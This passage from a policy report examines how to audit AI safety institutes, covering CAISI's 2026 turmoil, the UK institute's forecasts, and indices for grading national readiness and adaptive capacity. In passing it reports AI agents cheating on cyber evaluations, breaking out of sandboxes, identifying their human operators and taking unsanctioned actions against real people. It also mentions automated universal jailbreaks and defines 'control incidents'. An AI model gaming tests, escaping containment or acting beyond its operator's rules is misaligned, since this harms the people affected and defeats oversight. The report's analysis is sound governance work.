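- In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- On 2 June, Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. A week later the press reported that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its own evaluations.
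- In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, relays an official's explanation that the appointment had been an interim one from the start. NIST's director took over as acting head.
- In September President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reported. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably as a result.
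- In November the Associated Press reported, on the word of two former officials, that someone had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

None of this required a vote in Congress. In 2024, an auditor could have given a useful warning just by noting that the institute had no basis in statute, but would have missed the danger by assessing only its testers' skill.

CAISI's expertise lasted fairly well. It kept testing frontier models throughout, and it published its Kimi K3 assessment in July despite the general halt in publication. Its partnership with Scale AI, formed in February 2025 before the institute was renamed, also survived. In October 2026 the partnership produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports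 that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem and found that they mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. CAISI mainly lost control over its leadership, what it said publicly and its role in decisions.

The British institute also has no statutory basis. It too changed its name in 2025, from "Safety" to "Security", but it has kept its funding and still publishes several pieces of research a month. A body without a statute is exposed to a change of policy, but an auditor can't predict from this alone whether or when one will come.

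Two bills would give the American centre a legal basis. Senators introduced one in February 2026, and on 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved the other, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A statute would have kept Burns in the job and the evaluations public only if it had protected the director's tenure and required publication.

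### The value of being easy to change

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that its looseness also lets these bodies adapt, and the British record supports them. In July 2026 the institute showed that the usual limits on how much computing an AI agent may use in a test lower its measured capability. Later that month it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, and it then released a tool that helps testers follow what an agent did. It could publish these corrections to testing methods without waiting for anyone to amend a regulation.

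The American centre adapted even after it was weakened. On 16 October 2026, about three months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling such events. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the new category they defined, the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules. The agent is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. An event doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into the action. The practices also cover near misses and include advice to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in an organisation's security.

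An elected government can also reasonably choose to redirect an institute. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a standards institute does, and even the Republican senator Budd (2026), who defended CAISI in a letter to the White House, welcomed the NSA's involvement. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. In November, CAISI still had $10 million a year and no permanent head.

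The need for flexibility is a strong argument for letting an institute choose its own methods, but a weak one for leaving its mission, leadership and freedom to publish unsettled. Testers need to be free to change their tools, recruit quickly and drop a test that models have learned to cheat. It doesn't help them to be unsure who will lead them next month or whether they may publish. A legislature could set the mission, the head's term and the duty to publish in law while leaving pay, hiring and test design to the institute. An auditor should therefore assess separately how easily a body can change its own methods and how easily somebody else can change its purpose.

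### Who has checked the institutes

Much of the official scrutiny of CAISI in 2026 came from individual legislators. In June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the security agencies and, as far as possible, keep publishing. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the leadership changes, the deleted web pages and the halt in publication, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. These letters record useful dates and facts, but they do not assess the centre's performance against any criteria.

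Congress has had to set the centre's budget without such a measure. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, proposed raising the authorisation from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts, for much the same reason. The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers and money. That study would come closer to a capacity audit, though it would mostly examine the centre's structure.

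The Senate bill orders the Government Accountability Office, which carries out reviews for Congress, to review federal regulations that may hinder AI innovation. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* also lists audits of temporary fellows. Neither would assess how well the centre tests models. The Commerce Department's inspector general could do so, and in Britain the National Audit Office can examine how effectively a department spends its money, though not whether the government's policy is a good one. Such auditors can see internal files, and they would need that access because the most informative records (what the testers told a developer and what the developer then changed) are mostly confidential.

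American auditors may also need security clearance. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both helps set the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch errors, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

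### Checking the British institute's foresight

The British institute publishes so much that outsiders can begin to audit its foresight. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The trends report mainly described what the institute had already measured, but an auditor can still ask whether someone who planned using those trends would have been ready for 2026.

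Computer Weekly reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10 per cent roughly two years earlier. By early May 2026, two models had each completed one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That month the institute also announced that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. A reader of the earlier figures would have been right to expect further rapid gains, but anyone who extended the old trend would have underestimated them.

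The results on safeguards are harder to grade. The December report found that every system tested could be bypassed in some way, and this held up. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. The report also found that the institute's experts needed several hours, up from minutes, to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests. It is less clear whether this finding held up, because in February the institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can do the searching, the time experts need is a poorer measure of how safe a model is.

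The institute also tracks how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for recent models in July 2026. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the two ranges overlap. A narrower gap matters because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The institute gave both figures in the same publication, so an auditor testing its foresight would need any figure it published in 2025, before the newer models existed.

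All three checks are weaker because the institute supplied both the trend and most of the evidence used to check it. Its methods also changed. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that a capability score means little unless the test's computing budget is known. Part of an apparent acceleration could therefore come from larger computing budgets. The companies' disclosures of cyberattacks involving their models are better evidence that the danger had grown, because they come from outside the institute's tests.

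### Scoring forecasts that carry probabilities

Forecasters have a stricter method for this kind of check, called the Brier score. A forecaster states the probability of a clearly defined event by a certain date. When the date arrives, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

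Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The following forecasts and outcomes are invented:

| Invented forecast for the coming year | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a new attack simulation without help | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
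| The open-weight lag falls below four months | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A leading model withstands 40 hours of expert attack | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A developer delays a release because of the institute's tests | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The squared differences add up to 1.30, so the score is 0.325, which is worse than saying 50 per cent every time. Most of the total comes from the last line. If no developer had delayed a release, the score would have been 0.125, which is quite good. Four forecasts are too few to judge anyone by. Even twenty may provide less evidence than the number suggests, because forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together, depending on the general pace of progress.

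Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70 per cent, stating 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. A body can still improve its score by forecasting only near-certainties, so the auditor should choose the questions and compare the body's score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend will continue.

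A trend statement has no p to put into the formula, so an auditor would have to invent one. If the institute called something "likely" and it didn't happen, an auditor who read "likely" as 60 per cent would record 0.36, and one who read it as 90 per cent would record 0.81. The grade would therefore fail the test of whether two auditors can agree.

Numerical trends allow a cruder check. Suppose, in another invented case, that an institute finds that task length doubles every six months, but over the next year it doubles every four. Extending the trend predicts a fourfold increase, but the real increase is eightfold, so the prediction is half the true level. The comparison shows the size and direction of the error but not how confident the institute was. The institute could easily fix this by attaching a probability and a closing date to a dozen statements in each trends report, and keeping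 any sensitive ones sealed until the date has passed.

Foresight also has to come early enough for someone to prepare. The institute's work on "sandboxes", the isolated environments in which developers test AI agents, is a good case to check. In March 2026 the institute released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins that July, about four months after the institute had identified a closely related danger and built a way to measure it. But by the end of September the institute had also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described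 recent security changes to its tests and the work that remained. An auditor would want to know which of those changes the institute had considered in April.

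## A 24-country readiness assessment: grading from public documents

An auditor without access to a regulator's files can still compare countries from what they publish. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does this for 24 countries, grading how ready each is to deal with the risks of frontier AI. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The grades cover whole countries, so they reflect the work of ministries, standards bodies, universities and AI companies as well as regulators. The method is still useful for auditing a single regulator, because on many points a country needs both a rule and a record of having used it to get a high grade.

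### From documents to tiers

The researchers assessed six dimensions: institutions and organisation; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring, early warning and response; accountability and "ecosystem governance", which includes supply chains and open models; and international coordination and capacity building. They divided these into 22 secondary indicators, such as incident reporting, and then into 130 tertiary indicators. Each tertiary indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Across 24 countries, that gives 3,120 answers. The researchers' rules called for recording the publisher, title, date and web address of the evidence behind the answers.

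The researchers assessed laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026. For actions, such as investigations and emergency exercises, they counted records from 1 January 2024 to that date. A rule counted only if it addressed AI or explicitly mentioned AI systems, so a general data-protection law did not count, but a data-protection authority's decision on a particular AI product did.

For each secondary indicator, a country's answers put it in one of five tiers, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. The researchers wrote a logical condition for each tier, such as two particular facts plus at least one of three others, instead of adding up the Yes answers. They started at S and gave the country the first tier whose condition it met. A legislature can therefore look up which fact its country lacks for a higher tier. The researchers did not combine the 22 tiers into a score for a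 dimension or a country, or rank the countries.

### Incident reporting, worked in full

For the incident-reporting indicator, numbered 3.2, the researchers looked for six facts:

1. The country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
2. A law or formal rule obliges someone to report them.
3. Reporting explicitly covers near misses or other warning signs.
4. Institutions have a formal arrangement for passing incident information to one another or to the public.
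5. Authorities have published a record of receiving, handling or reporting a specific incident since 2024.
6. Authorities have responded to incidents in the country that appear in public databases.

An S requires facts 1, 2, 4 and 5, and either 3 or 6. An A requires 1, 2 and 5. Any one of 1, 2 and 4 is enough for a B, and so are 5 and 6 together. A country with only 5 or only 6 gets a C. The countries in this table are invented:

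| What the researchers find | Tier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | D |
| A record of one incident, but no channel, duty or sharing arrangement | C |
| A reporting channel and nothing else | B |
| A channel and a legal duty | B |
| A channel, a legal duty, near-miss coverage and a sharing arrangement | B |
| A channel, a legal duty and a record of one incident | A |
| A channel, a legal duty, a record of one incident, a sharing arrangement and near-miss coverage | S |

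The step from B to A is the best feature of the method. A government can set up a reporting channel and a reporting duty on paper, but it can't get an A until its authorities have received a report of a real incident and published that they received it. A country that has copied another's reporting rules for show (isomorphic mimicry) therefore stops at B.

The standard for an A is low, though. A single official record in 32 months is enough, while the OECD's monitor of media reports recorded about 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. An authority that acted within two days would get the same tier as one that took eleven months, or one that acknowledged the report and then did nothing. The researchers could add a measure of speed fairly easily, because they already note the date of each official document and would only need the date the incident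 became public to calculate the response time.

Tier B is much less informative. Of the 64 possible combinations of Yes and No, 50 result in a B, though many would be rare in practice. No country can get an A without a legal duty to report, so a country with only a web form gets the same grade as one whose developers report every incident voluntarily and whose authorities handle each report well. That requirement suits a body like the AI Office better than the British institute, which works by agreement.

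Fact 6 is also ambiguous. The criteria don't make clear whether authorities must have responded to one recorded incident or to most of them, so two careful auditors could give different answers.

### Budgets, audits and follow-up

Indicator 1.3 deals with the money and organisation behind AI governance and with how a government checks its own use of AI. It has seven facts:

1. A permanent body or post is responsible for AI governance.
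2. Mandatory rules govern the government's own use of AI.
3. The government has published a dedicated budget or funding programme for AI governance.
4. The public can consult a register of government AI applications.
5. Civil servants can take AI training.
6. An audit or oversight body has published an inspection report on the government's AI governance or use since 2024.
7. Public records show that the government adopted the report's recommendations or corrected the problems.

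Suppose a country has only a permanent AI governance body, which gives it a C. It rises to B when the government publishes a budget for the work, and to A when the government adopts mandatory rules for its own use of AI. It stays at A if the national auditor then publishes an inspection report, and reaches S once public records show that the government acted on the report.

That last step comes close to a test of adaptability, because it requires both a finding and a documented change. The budget item is much cruder. The British and American institutes would each get a Yes despite their very different budgets, and so would an institute with a few thousand dollars. Similarly, an audit report that condemned the government's controls would count as much toward the country's tier as one that praised them, which is defensible if the aim is to record whether an audit took place.

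Oddly, the conditions also give a B to a country with a permanent body and a training course, but a C to one with a permanent body, a published audit and documented corrections if it has no rules, budget, register or training. This is because records of use count only once the formal arrangements are in place. An auditor who cares more about abilities could give a B for a documented correction alone.

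### The results

The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", which overstates the stability of an A that depends on one incident record. The percentages below are shares of all the tiers awarded in a dimension. For example, institutions and organisation has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 tiers, about 49 of which were S or A.

| Dimension | S or A | Most countries at S or A | Fewest countries at S or A |
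|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards: 16 | Resources and internal oversight (1.3): 7 |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks: 16 | Registration, auditing and anomaly detection: 6 |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies: 14 | Cross-border notification and joint exercises: 7 |
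| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports: 10 | Incident reporting (3.2): 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling: 11 | Control over deployment: 5 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents: about 8 | Data, supply chains and open models: 5 |

Governments may write rules more readily than they use them, and the narrowest indicators are consistent with this. To get an A on deployment control, supply chains, incident reporting or registration, a country needs a record of action, such as a suspended product, an investigation or an inspection. On the three widest indicators, it can get an A by publishing documents and joining organisations.

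But the same pattern would appear if an A were harder to get in some dimensions than in others. One accountability indicator, for example, requires both a cross-border investigation or similar cooperation and a ruling or decision about a foreign AI provider. The gap between 51 and 27 per cent therefore reflects both differences in countries' abilities and differences in how hard the tests are. Two indicators also break the pattern. More than half the countries got S or A for laws and policies, where an A requires a penalty, an investigation or at least a regulatory meeting about a specific product, but only seven got S or A for resources and internal oversight, where an A requires no such action.

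The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* makes the first reading more plausible. It found that governments' progress with digital technology was mostly in strategies, frameworks and enabling conditions, and much less in consistent use. But it covers how governments run their own services, so it supports the pattern only by analogy.

A country can get an A on the widest indicator without having updated anything, even though the indicator's full name includes "dynamic updating capacity". An A requires national AI standards, which may be identical copies of international ones, and participating membership of the committee that writes the international standards. The country also needs one of three things: a certification or testing scheme, a standardisation plan, or a standard that it has published, revised or reviewed since 2024.

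The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The evidence on poorer countries is limited because that group has only three members, so a new law in one country can change the share of the group that meets an indicator by 33 percentage points.

### What public documents miss

A No means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that an arrangement may exist without public evidence and that countries differ in how much they disclose, but a No still lowers a country's tier. A country therefore gets no credit for an agency that handles incidents well but in secret, and its government can raise the tier by publishing a summary of work it has done for years.

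Rewarding publication has some merit, since outsiders can check a published record, but it is also easy to exploit. To get an A in risk monitoring, a government needs to make an institution responsible for the task, publish a risk assessment and issue a warning. Nobody checks whether the warning came early or turned out to be right, which is what someone auditing foresight would most want to know.

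A country can also keep a Yes while its institutions weaken. The American centre lost two heads and much of its freedom to publish in 2026, but at the end of August it would still have counted as a national AI safety institute, and any official risk report from 2024 would still have counted as recent output. The World Internet Conference (2026) plans to produce its reports annually. If later editions keep January 2024 as the starting date, an authority that stopped acting in 2025 would keep its Yes indefinitely. Moving the starting date forward each year would solve this.

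The AI Office has no grade because the researchers did not assess the EU itself. They did credit France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations that apply directly in those countries. The three countries can therefore get a Yes for binding rules on general-purpose models, even though only the Commission can enforce those rules. One EU law can also count three times, and so account for 12.5 percentage points of an indicator's result.

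Companies' work can also count in place of a regulator's. A country gets an A in red teaming and system evaluation if domestic institutions have published adversarial tests of a specific model and results for a whole system or agent. The accepted sources include developers' own safety documents, so a country that is home to a leading AI company could get the A even if no public official had tested a model.

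Outsiders would struggle to check any of these grades. The conditions for every tier are public, but the report omits the 3,120 answers, the documents behind them, and any figure for how often two researchers agreed. The yes/no format should make agreement easier than expert ratings would, but a second team would have to repeat the search to confirm that.

### Who did the grading

China is one of the 24 countries, and everyone in the writing group comes from an institution in China: Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences or the World Internet Conference itself. One of the project's two leaders, Zeng Yi, is the dean of Beijing-AISI, according to China Daily (2025). The other, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge. The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit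 amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote speech at the conference's 2026 Wuzhen summit, which shows that the conference has official backing.

The longer list of experts and contributors includes people from state bodies, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Internet Network Information Center, and from state-owned telecoms companies. Others work for AI companies that the rules would govern, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. Foreign contributors include people from the British Standards Institution, SaferAI and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. None of the leading American AI developers is on the list. The World Internet Conference says the conclusions don't represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

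None of this shows that the grades are biased, and not ranking countries removes the most obvious temptation. But the writers may have graded some of their own work, because one indicator gives a country credit for a safety benchmark from a domestic institution, and Beijing-AISI runs one called ForesightSafety Bench. The choice of what to grade matters too. A country without a registration or filing scheme for AI can't get above C on the registration indicator, and China has required companies to file certain algorithms with the government since 2022. Registration is a reasonable thing to ask about, since the EU's AI Act also provides for a register of high-risk systems, but a team from a country that relies on voluntary testing might have asked about something else.

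### Other readiness indices

Most other international comparisons are less useful for auditing regulators. The best known is probably the Government AI Readiness Index, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote for the consultancy Oxford Insights. They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators to assess how far each government can use AI to benefit the public. The indicators cover governance and resilience, but also computing infrastructure and the maturity of the AI industry. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classes the index among those that measure AI development and adoption, not governance. The United States comes first largely because of its companies, research institutions and computing power, so its rank reveals very little about CAISI.

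The index also distinguishes poorly between governments at the top. Egypt, the UK, Serbia and Australia all scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. That score covers a government's policy vision, the resources it has committed and its international cooperation, so a country can score 100 without having anyone who could test a frontier model.

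China's position shows how much a ranking can depend on method. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) reported that China was sixth in the index's December 2025 version. China was eighth in the version that replaced it a month later, up from 23rd in the previous edition, which had measured something different. Iida and colleagues think its true position is probably higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does. A Chinese index from July 2026, described in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), put China second.

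The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index in February to track how governments are implementing its recommendation on AI. According to the OECD, the index combines 28 indicators in five policy areas and covers member countries, which excludes China, India and Singapore. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, warns against treating such indicators as a complete picture of the quality of governance in practice. A composite measure of a country's whole AI ecosystem can't show whether its regulator revised a test or acted on an incident. The OECD also has an AI maturity score, but according to its *Adopting and governing AI in government*, this grades central governments as users of AI. The score has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States.

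UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is a set of questions that helps a country examine its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure against UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Many countries have used it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a review by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The methodology can help a government that is still deciding what kind of regulator it needs, but it assesses the whole country and doesn't test how an existing regulator performs when something goes wrong.

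A separate UNESCO project comes closer to that question. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) stresses, in its account of an expert roundtable, that supervisors need "new reflexes" as well as new legal powers. In one chapter, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute proposes that they keep "evidence libraries" of precedents, failures and corrective actions. This is advice, not a measurement, but a regulator that kept such a library with dated entries would give auditors much of what they can't find in public documents.

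## The Adaptive Capacity Wheel and the city capabilities index: scoring adaptability directly

The 24-country assessment shows whether governments have rules and have used them, but reveals little about whether an authority can change its own methods. Two research teams have tried to score that ability directly. A Dutch group designed the Adaptive Capacity Wheel to judge whether laws and policies help a society adjust to climate change, and University College London (UCL) is developing a Public Sector Capabilities Index for city governments. Nobody seems to have applied either tool to an AI regulator, so an auditor would have to adapt criteria written for climate policy and city government.

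### The Wheel's 22 criteria

*The Adaptive Capacity Wheel* (Gupta, Termeer and colleagues, 2010) argued that a society must be able to change its institutions as fast as its environment changes. It uses "institutions" to mean systems of rules, procedures and programmes. An earlier working paper, *Institutions for Climate Change* (Gupta, Termeer and colleagues, 2008), stresses that institutions are not organisations and cannot act. The Wheel therefore suits the EU's AI Act better than it suits the AI Office, though many of its criteria make sense for both.

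The criteria belong to six dimensions. Variety, learning capacity and room for autonomous change are included because climate change is uncertain and can bring sudden extremes. The other three, leadership, resources and fair governance, help almost any policy work.

Gupta, Termeer and colleagues (2011), in *Institutions for Adaptation*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. The researchers study the criteria and decide exactly what they are assessing.
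2. They collect evidence on each criterion from interviews, observation or documents.
3. Several researchers score each criterion from −2 (the institution hinders adaptation) through 0 (no effect) to 2 (it helps).
4. They discuss the scores with people who work in the field, and change them if necessary.
5. They colour a wheel-shaped chart from red to green and publish it with a written explanation.

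The researchers average the scores for each dimension and for the whole wheel. An average above 1 counts as positive and one between 0 and 1 as slightly positive, with matching negative bands below zero.

### A nature law and a water agreement

The team tried the Wheel on Dutch policy in *How to assess the adaptive capacity of legislation and policies* (Klostermann, Gupta and colleagues, 2009). They summarised 93 documents on climate policy, nature, water, agriculture and spatial planning, then scored 23 documents or sets of documents. The table gives their scores for a 1998 nature protection law and a 2003 water management agreement between the Dutch state and provinces, municipalities and water boards.

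| Dimension | Criterion | What scorers look for | Nature law | Water agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Problem frames | Room for different views of the problem | −2 | −1 |
| Variety | Actors, levels and sectors | Involvement of many groups and levels of government | 1 | 1 |
| Variety | Diversity of solutions | A wide range of policy options | 2 | 1 |
| Variety | Redundancy | Overlapping measures and back-ups | −2 | 2 |
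| Learning capacity | Trust | Arrangements that promote respect and trust | −1 | 1 |
| Learning capacity | Single-loop learning | Routines that improve with experience | 2 | 2 |
| Learning capacity | Double-loop learning | Changes in underlying assumptions | −2 | 1 |
| Learning capacity | Discussing doubts | Openness about uncertainty | 2 | 0 |
| Learning capacity | Institutional memory | Monitoring and evaluation | 2 | 2 |
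| Autonomous change | Access to information | Data and early warnings that individuals can use | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomous change | Acting to a plan | Plans and scripts, especially for disasters | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomous change | Capacity to improvise | Freedom for people to organise and innovate | −2 | 2 |
| Leadership | Visionary | Room for long-term vision and reformers | −2 | 1 |
| Leadership | Entrepreneurial | Room for leaders who get things started | −2 | 1 |
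| Leadership | Collaborative | Room for leaders who bring groups together | −2 | 2 |
| Resources | Authority | Accepted or legitimate power | 1 | 2 |
| Resources | Human | Expertise and labour | 1 | 2 |
| Resources | Financial | Money to carry out the policy | 0 | 1 |
| Fair governance | Legitimacy | Public support | 2 | 1 |
| Fair governance | Equity | Fair rules | 0 | 0 |
| Fair governance | Responsiveness | Response to society | −2 | 0 |
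| Fair governance | Accountability | Procedures for holding people to account | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **−3** | **23** |

The nature law's learning scores are the most useful for thinking about AI. The law scored 2 for single-loop learning because officials monitor protected areas, report regularly and can adjust their plans, but −2 for double-loop learning because its goals are fixed. An AI regulator could get the same scores if it refined its tests every month but never asked whether testing models before release still catches the most serious dangers.

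Some of the scores depend on formal structure. The legitimacy criterion is about public support, but the nature law got a 2 because the national government had formally approved it and it followed EU directives. The water agreement got a 1 for double-loop learning because its new climate scenarios allowed people to challenge old assumptions, although the criterion calls for evidence that assumptions have changed. The scorers gave the nature law a 1 for access to information and commented that the information was "probably accessible??". Scorers who work only from documents can often see what the rules permit but not what people do.

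Across all 23 documents, totals ranged from −11 for the EU's protected-area rules to 28 for the National Water Plan. The nature sector scored lowest, largely because conservation aims to keep things as they are. Klostermann and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a failure of the institutions. AI law also contains rules that should be hard to change. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, for example, leaves developers no room to improvise, and marking it down for that would be odd. The American centre's troubles in 2026 showed the value of making a body's methods easy to change and its mission hard to change, but a Wheel total doesn't separate the two.

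### What averaging does to the scores

In 2009 the team added the scores up instead of averaging them, and coloured any document with at least 18 points green. Twelve of the 23 documents qualified. If the team had averaged the 22 criteria and used its 2011 bands, only four of those twelve would have stayed green. The nature law would have dropped from neutral to slightly negative. (The 2009 paper also gives the maximum total as 42, but 22 criteria at 2 points each make 44.)

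Adding up the scores gives learning capacity, which has five criteria, more weight than leadership, which has three. Averaging within each dimension first gives the dimensions equal weight, but then each leadership criterion counts for more than each learning criterion. Gupta and colleagues used equal weights because they lacked the information to choose others, and they warn that the criteria are not really additive. Some criteria conflict; for example, a strong leader may reduce the variety of approaches that people try.

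*Assessing institutional capacities to adapt to climate change* (Grothmann, Grecksch and colleagues, 2013) applied the Wheel to water management, flood and coastal protection, civil protection and regional planning around Bremen and Oldenburg in Germany. It rated the original criteria from 1 to 5 and added two dimensions, rated from 1 to 4, for whether officials wanted to adapt and whether they believed they could. To get an overall grade, it divided each dimension's rating by its maximum and averaged the results, counting anything from 0.34 to 0.66 as "medium".

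This formula scores low-rated sectors too high. A sector rated "low", or 2, on all eight dimensions would get 0.4 on six of them and 0.5 on the other two. The average is 0.425, which counts as medium. This happens because the lowest possible rating is 1, not 0. Subtracting 1 from both the rating and the maximum before dividing would give 0.27, which correctly counts as low. Raters could avoid such results by overriding the formula, provided they explained why in writing.

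No formula solves the "weakest link" problem, which Grothmann and colleagues also raise. An average lets strengths offset weaknesses, even when a weakness is decisive. Suppose an AI regulator's staff can redesign a test within a week, but developers won't give them the new models. A high score for learning doesn't make up for that lack of access. Auditors could instead use the lowest dimension's score as the overall grade, but then a good regulator could get a bad grade because of a minor criterion. It is safer to publish the full set of scores and say which weaknesses matter most.

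Averages across interviewees can also mislead. In regional planning, some local authorities wanted to adapt much more than others, but the published rating was "low". The German team found its written analyses far more useful than the ratings, and left numbers off its coloured wheels so that readers would not think the ratings were precise.

### When two scorers disagree

Klostermann and colleagues scored in three rounds. One researcher proposed scores, a specialist in the sector reviewed them, and three team members settled the final scores together. The researchers later compared all the documents on one criterion at a time and found that they had scored inconsistently. They had particular trouble choosing between 1 and 2, and between −1 and −2. In Germany, a second member of the team reviewed each assessment and discussed any disagreement until both accepted a rating.

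These procedures probably improved the scores, but they don't show how reliable the method is. A reviewer who has already seen a colleague's 2 may be reluctant to write −1. Neither paper reports how often two people scoring separately agreed. Auditors could measure this by having each scorer finish alone and keeping those first scores after the discussion.

In a hypothetical example, two auditors separately score an AI regulator on the five learning criteria, using the same evidence.

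| Criterion | Evidence | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Interview question to developers: "When did you last tell the regulator about a problem it would not have found?" Two of three describe a recent case. | 1 | 1 |
| Single-loop learning | Two dated versions of a test protocol. Testers raised the computing budget nine months after finding that the old one was too low. | 2 | 1 |
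| Double-loop learning | Board minutes. Members debated whether testing before release was still enough, and changed nothing. | 1 | −1 |
| Discussing doubts | Published evaluations state their uncertainties. Interview question to testers: "What happened when you last disagreed with a finding?" Two of four say a manager cut their caveats. | 2 | 0 |
| Institutional memory | A register of past evaluations, which records the developer's response in about half the cases. | 1 | 1 |
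| **Average** | | **1.4** | **0.4** |

Auditor A would colour the regulator's learning capacity green, while B would call it only slightly positive. They disagree most about whether a debate counts as learning when nothing changes, and whether to believe the published evaluations or the testers. Averaging their scores gives 0.9, which hides both disagreements. On the full wheel, the one-point gap between their learning scores would change the overall average by only 0.17.

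Written rules for evidence would help the auditors agree. Suppose they decide that double-loop learning can't score above 0 without a dated change to an assumption, that a debate without a change is neutral, and that testers' specific accounts outweigh general statements in published reports. Both auditors would then give 0 for double-loop learning and for discussing doubts, and their averages would be 0.8 and 0.6, in the same band. They would still differ on whether a revision that took nine months deserves a 1 or a 2, which a rule about time could settle.

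Klostermann and colleagues chose not to fix a list of what counts as evidence, because people will keep inventing new ways to adapt. Strict rules help scorers agree, but may lead them to overlook a good arrangement that nobody anticipated. An auditor could allow exceptions to the rules and require a written reason for each.

Once the auditors have scored all 22 criteria, they can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

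κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

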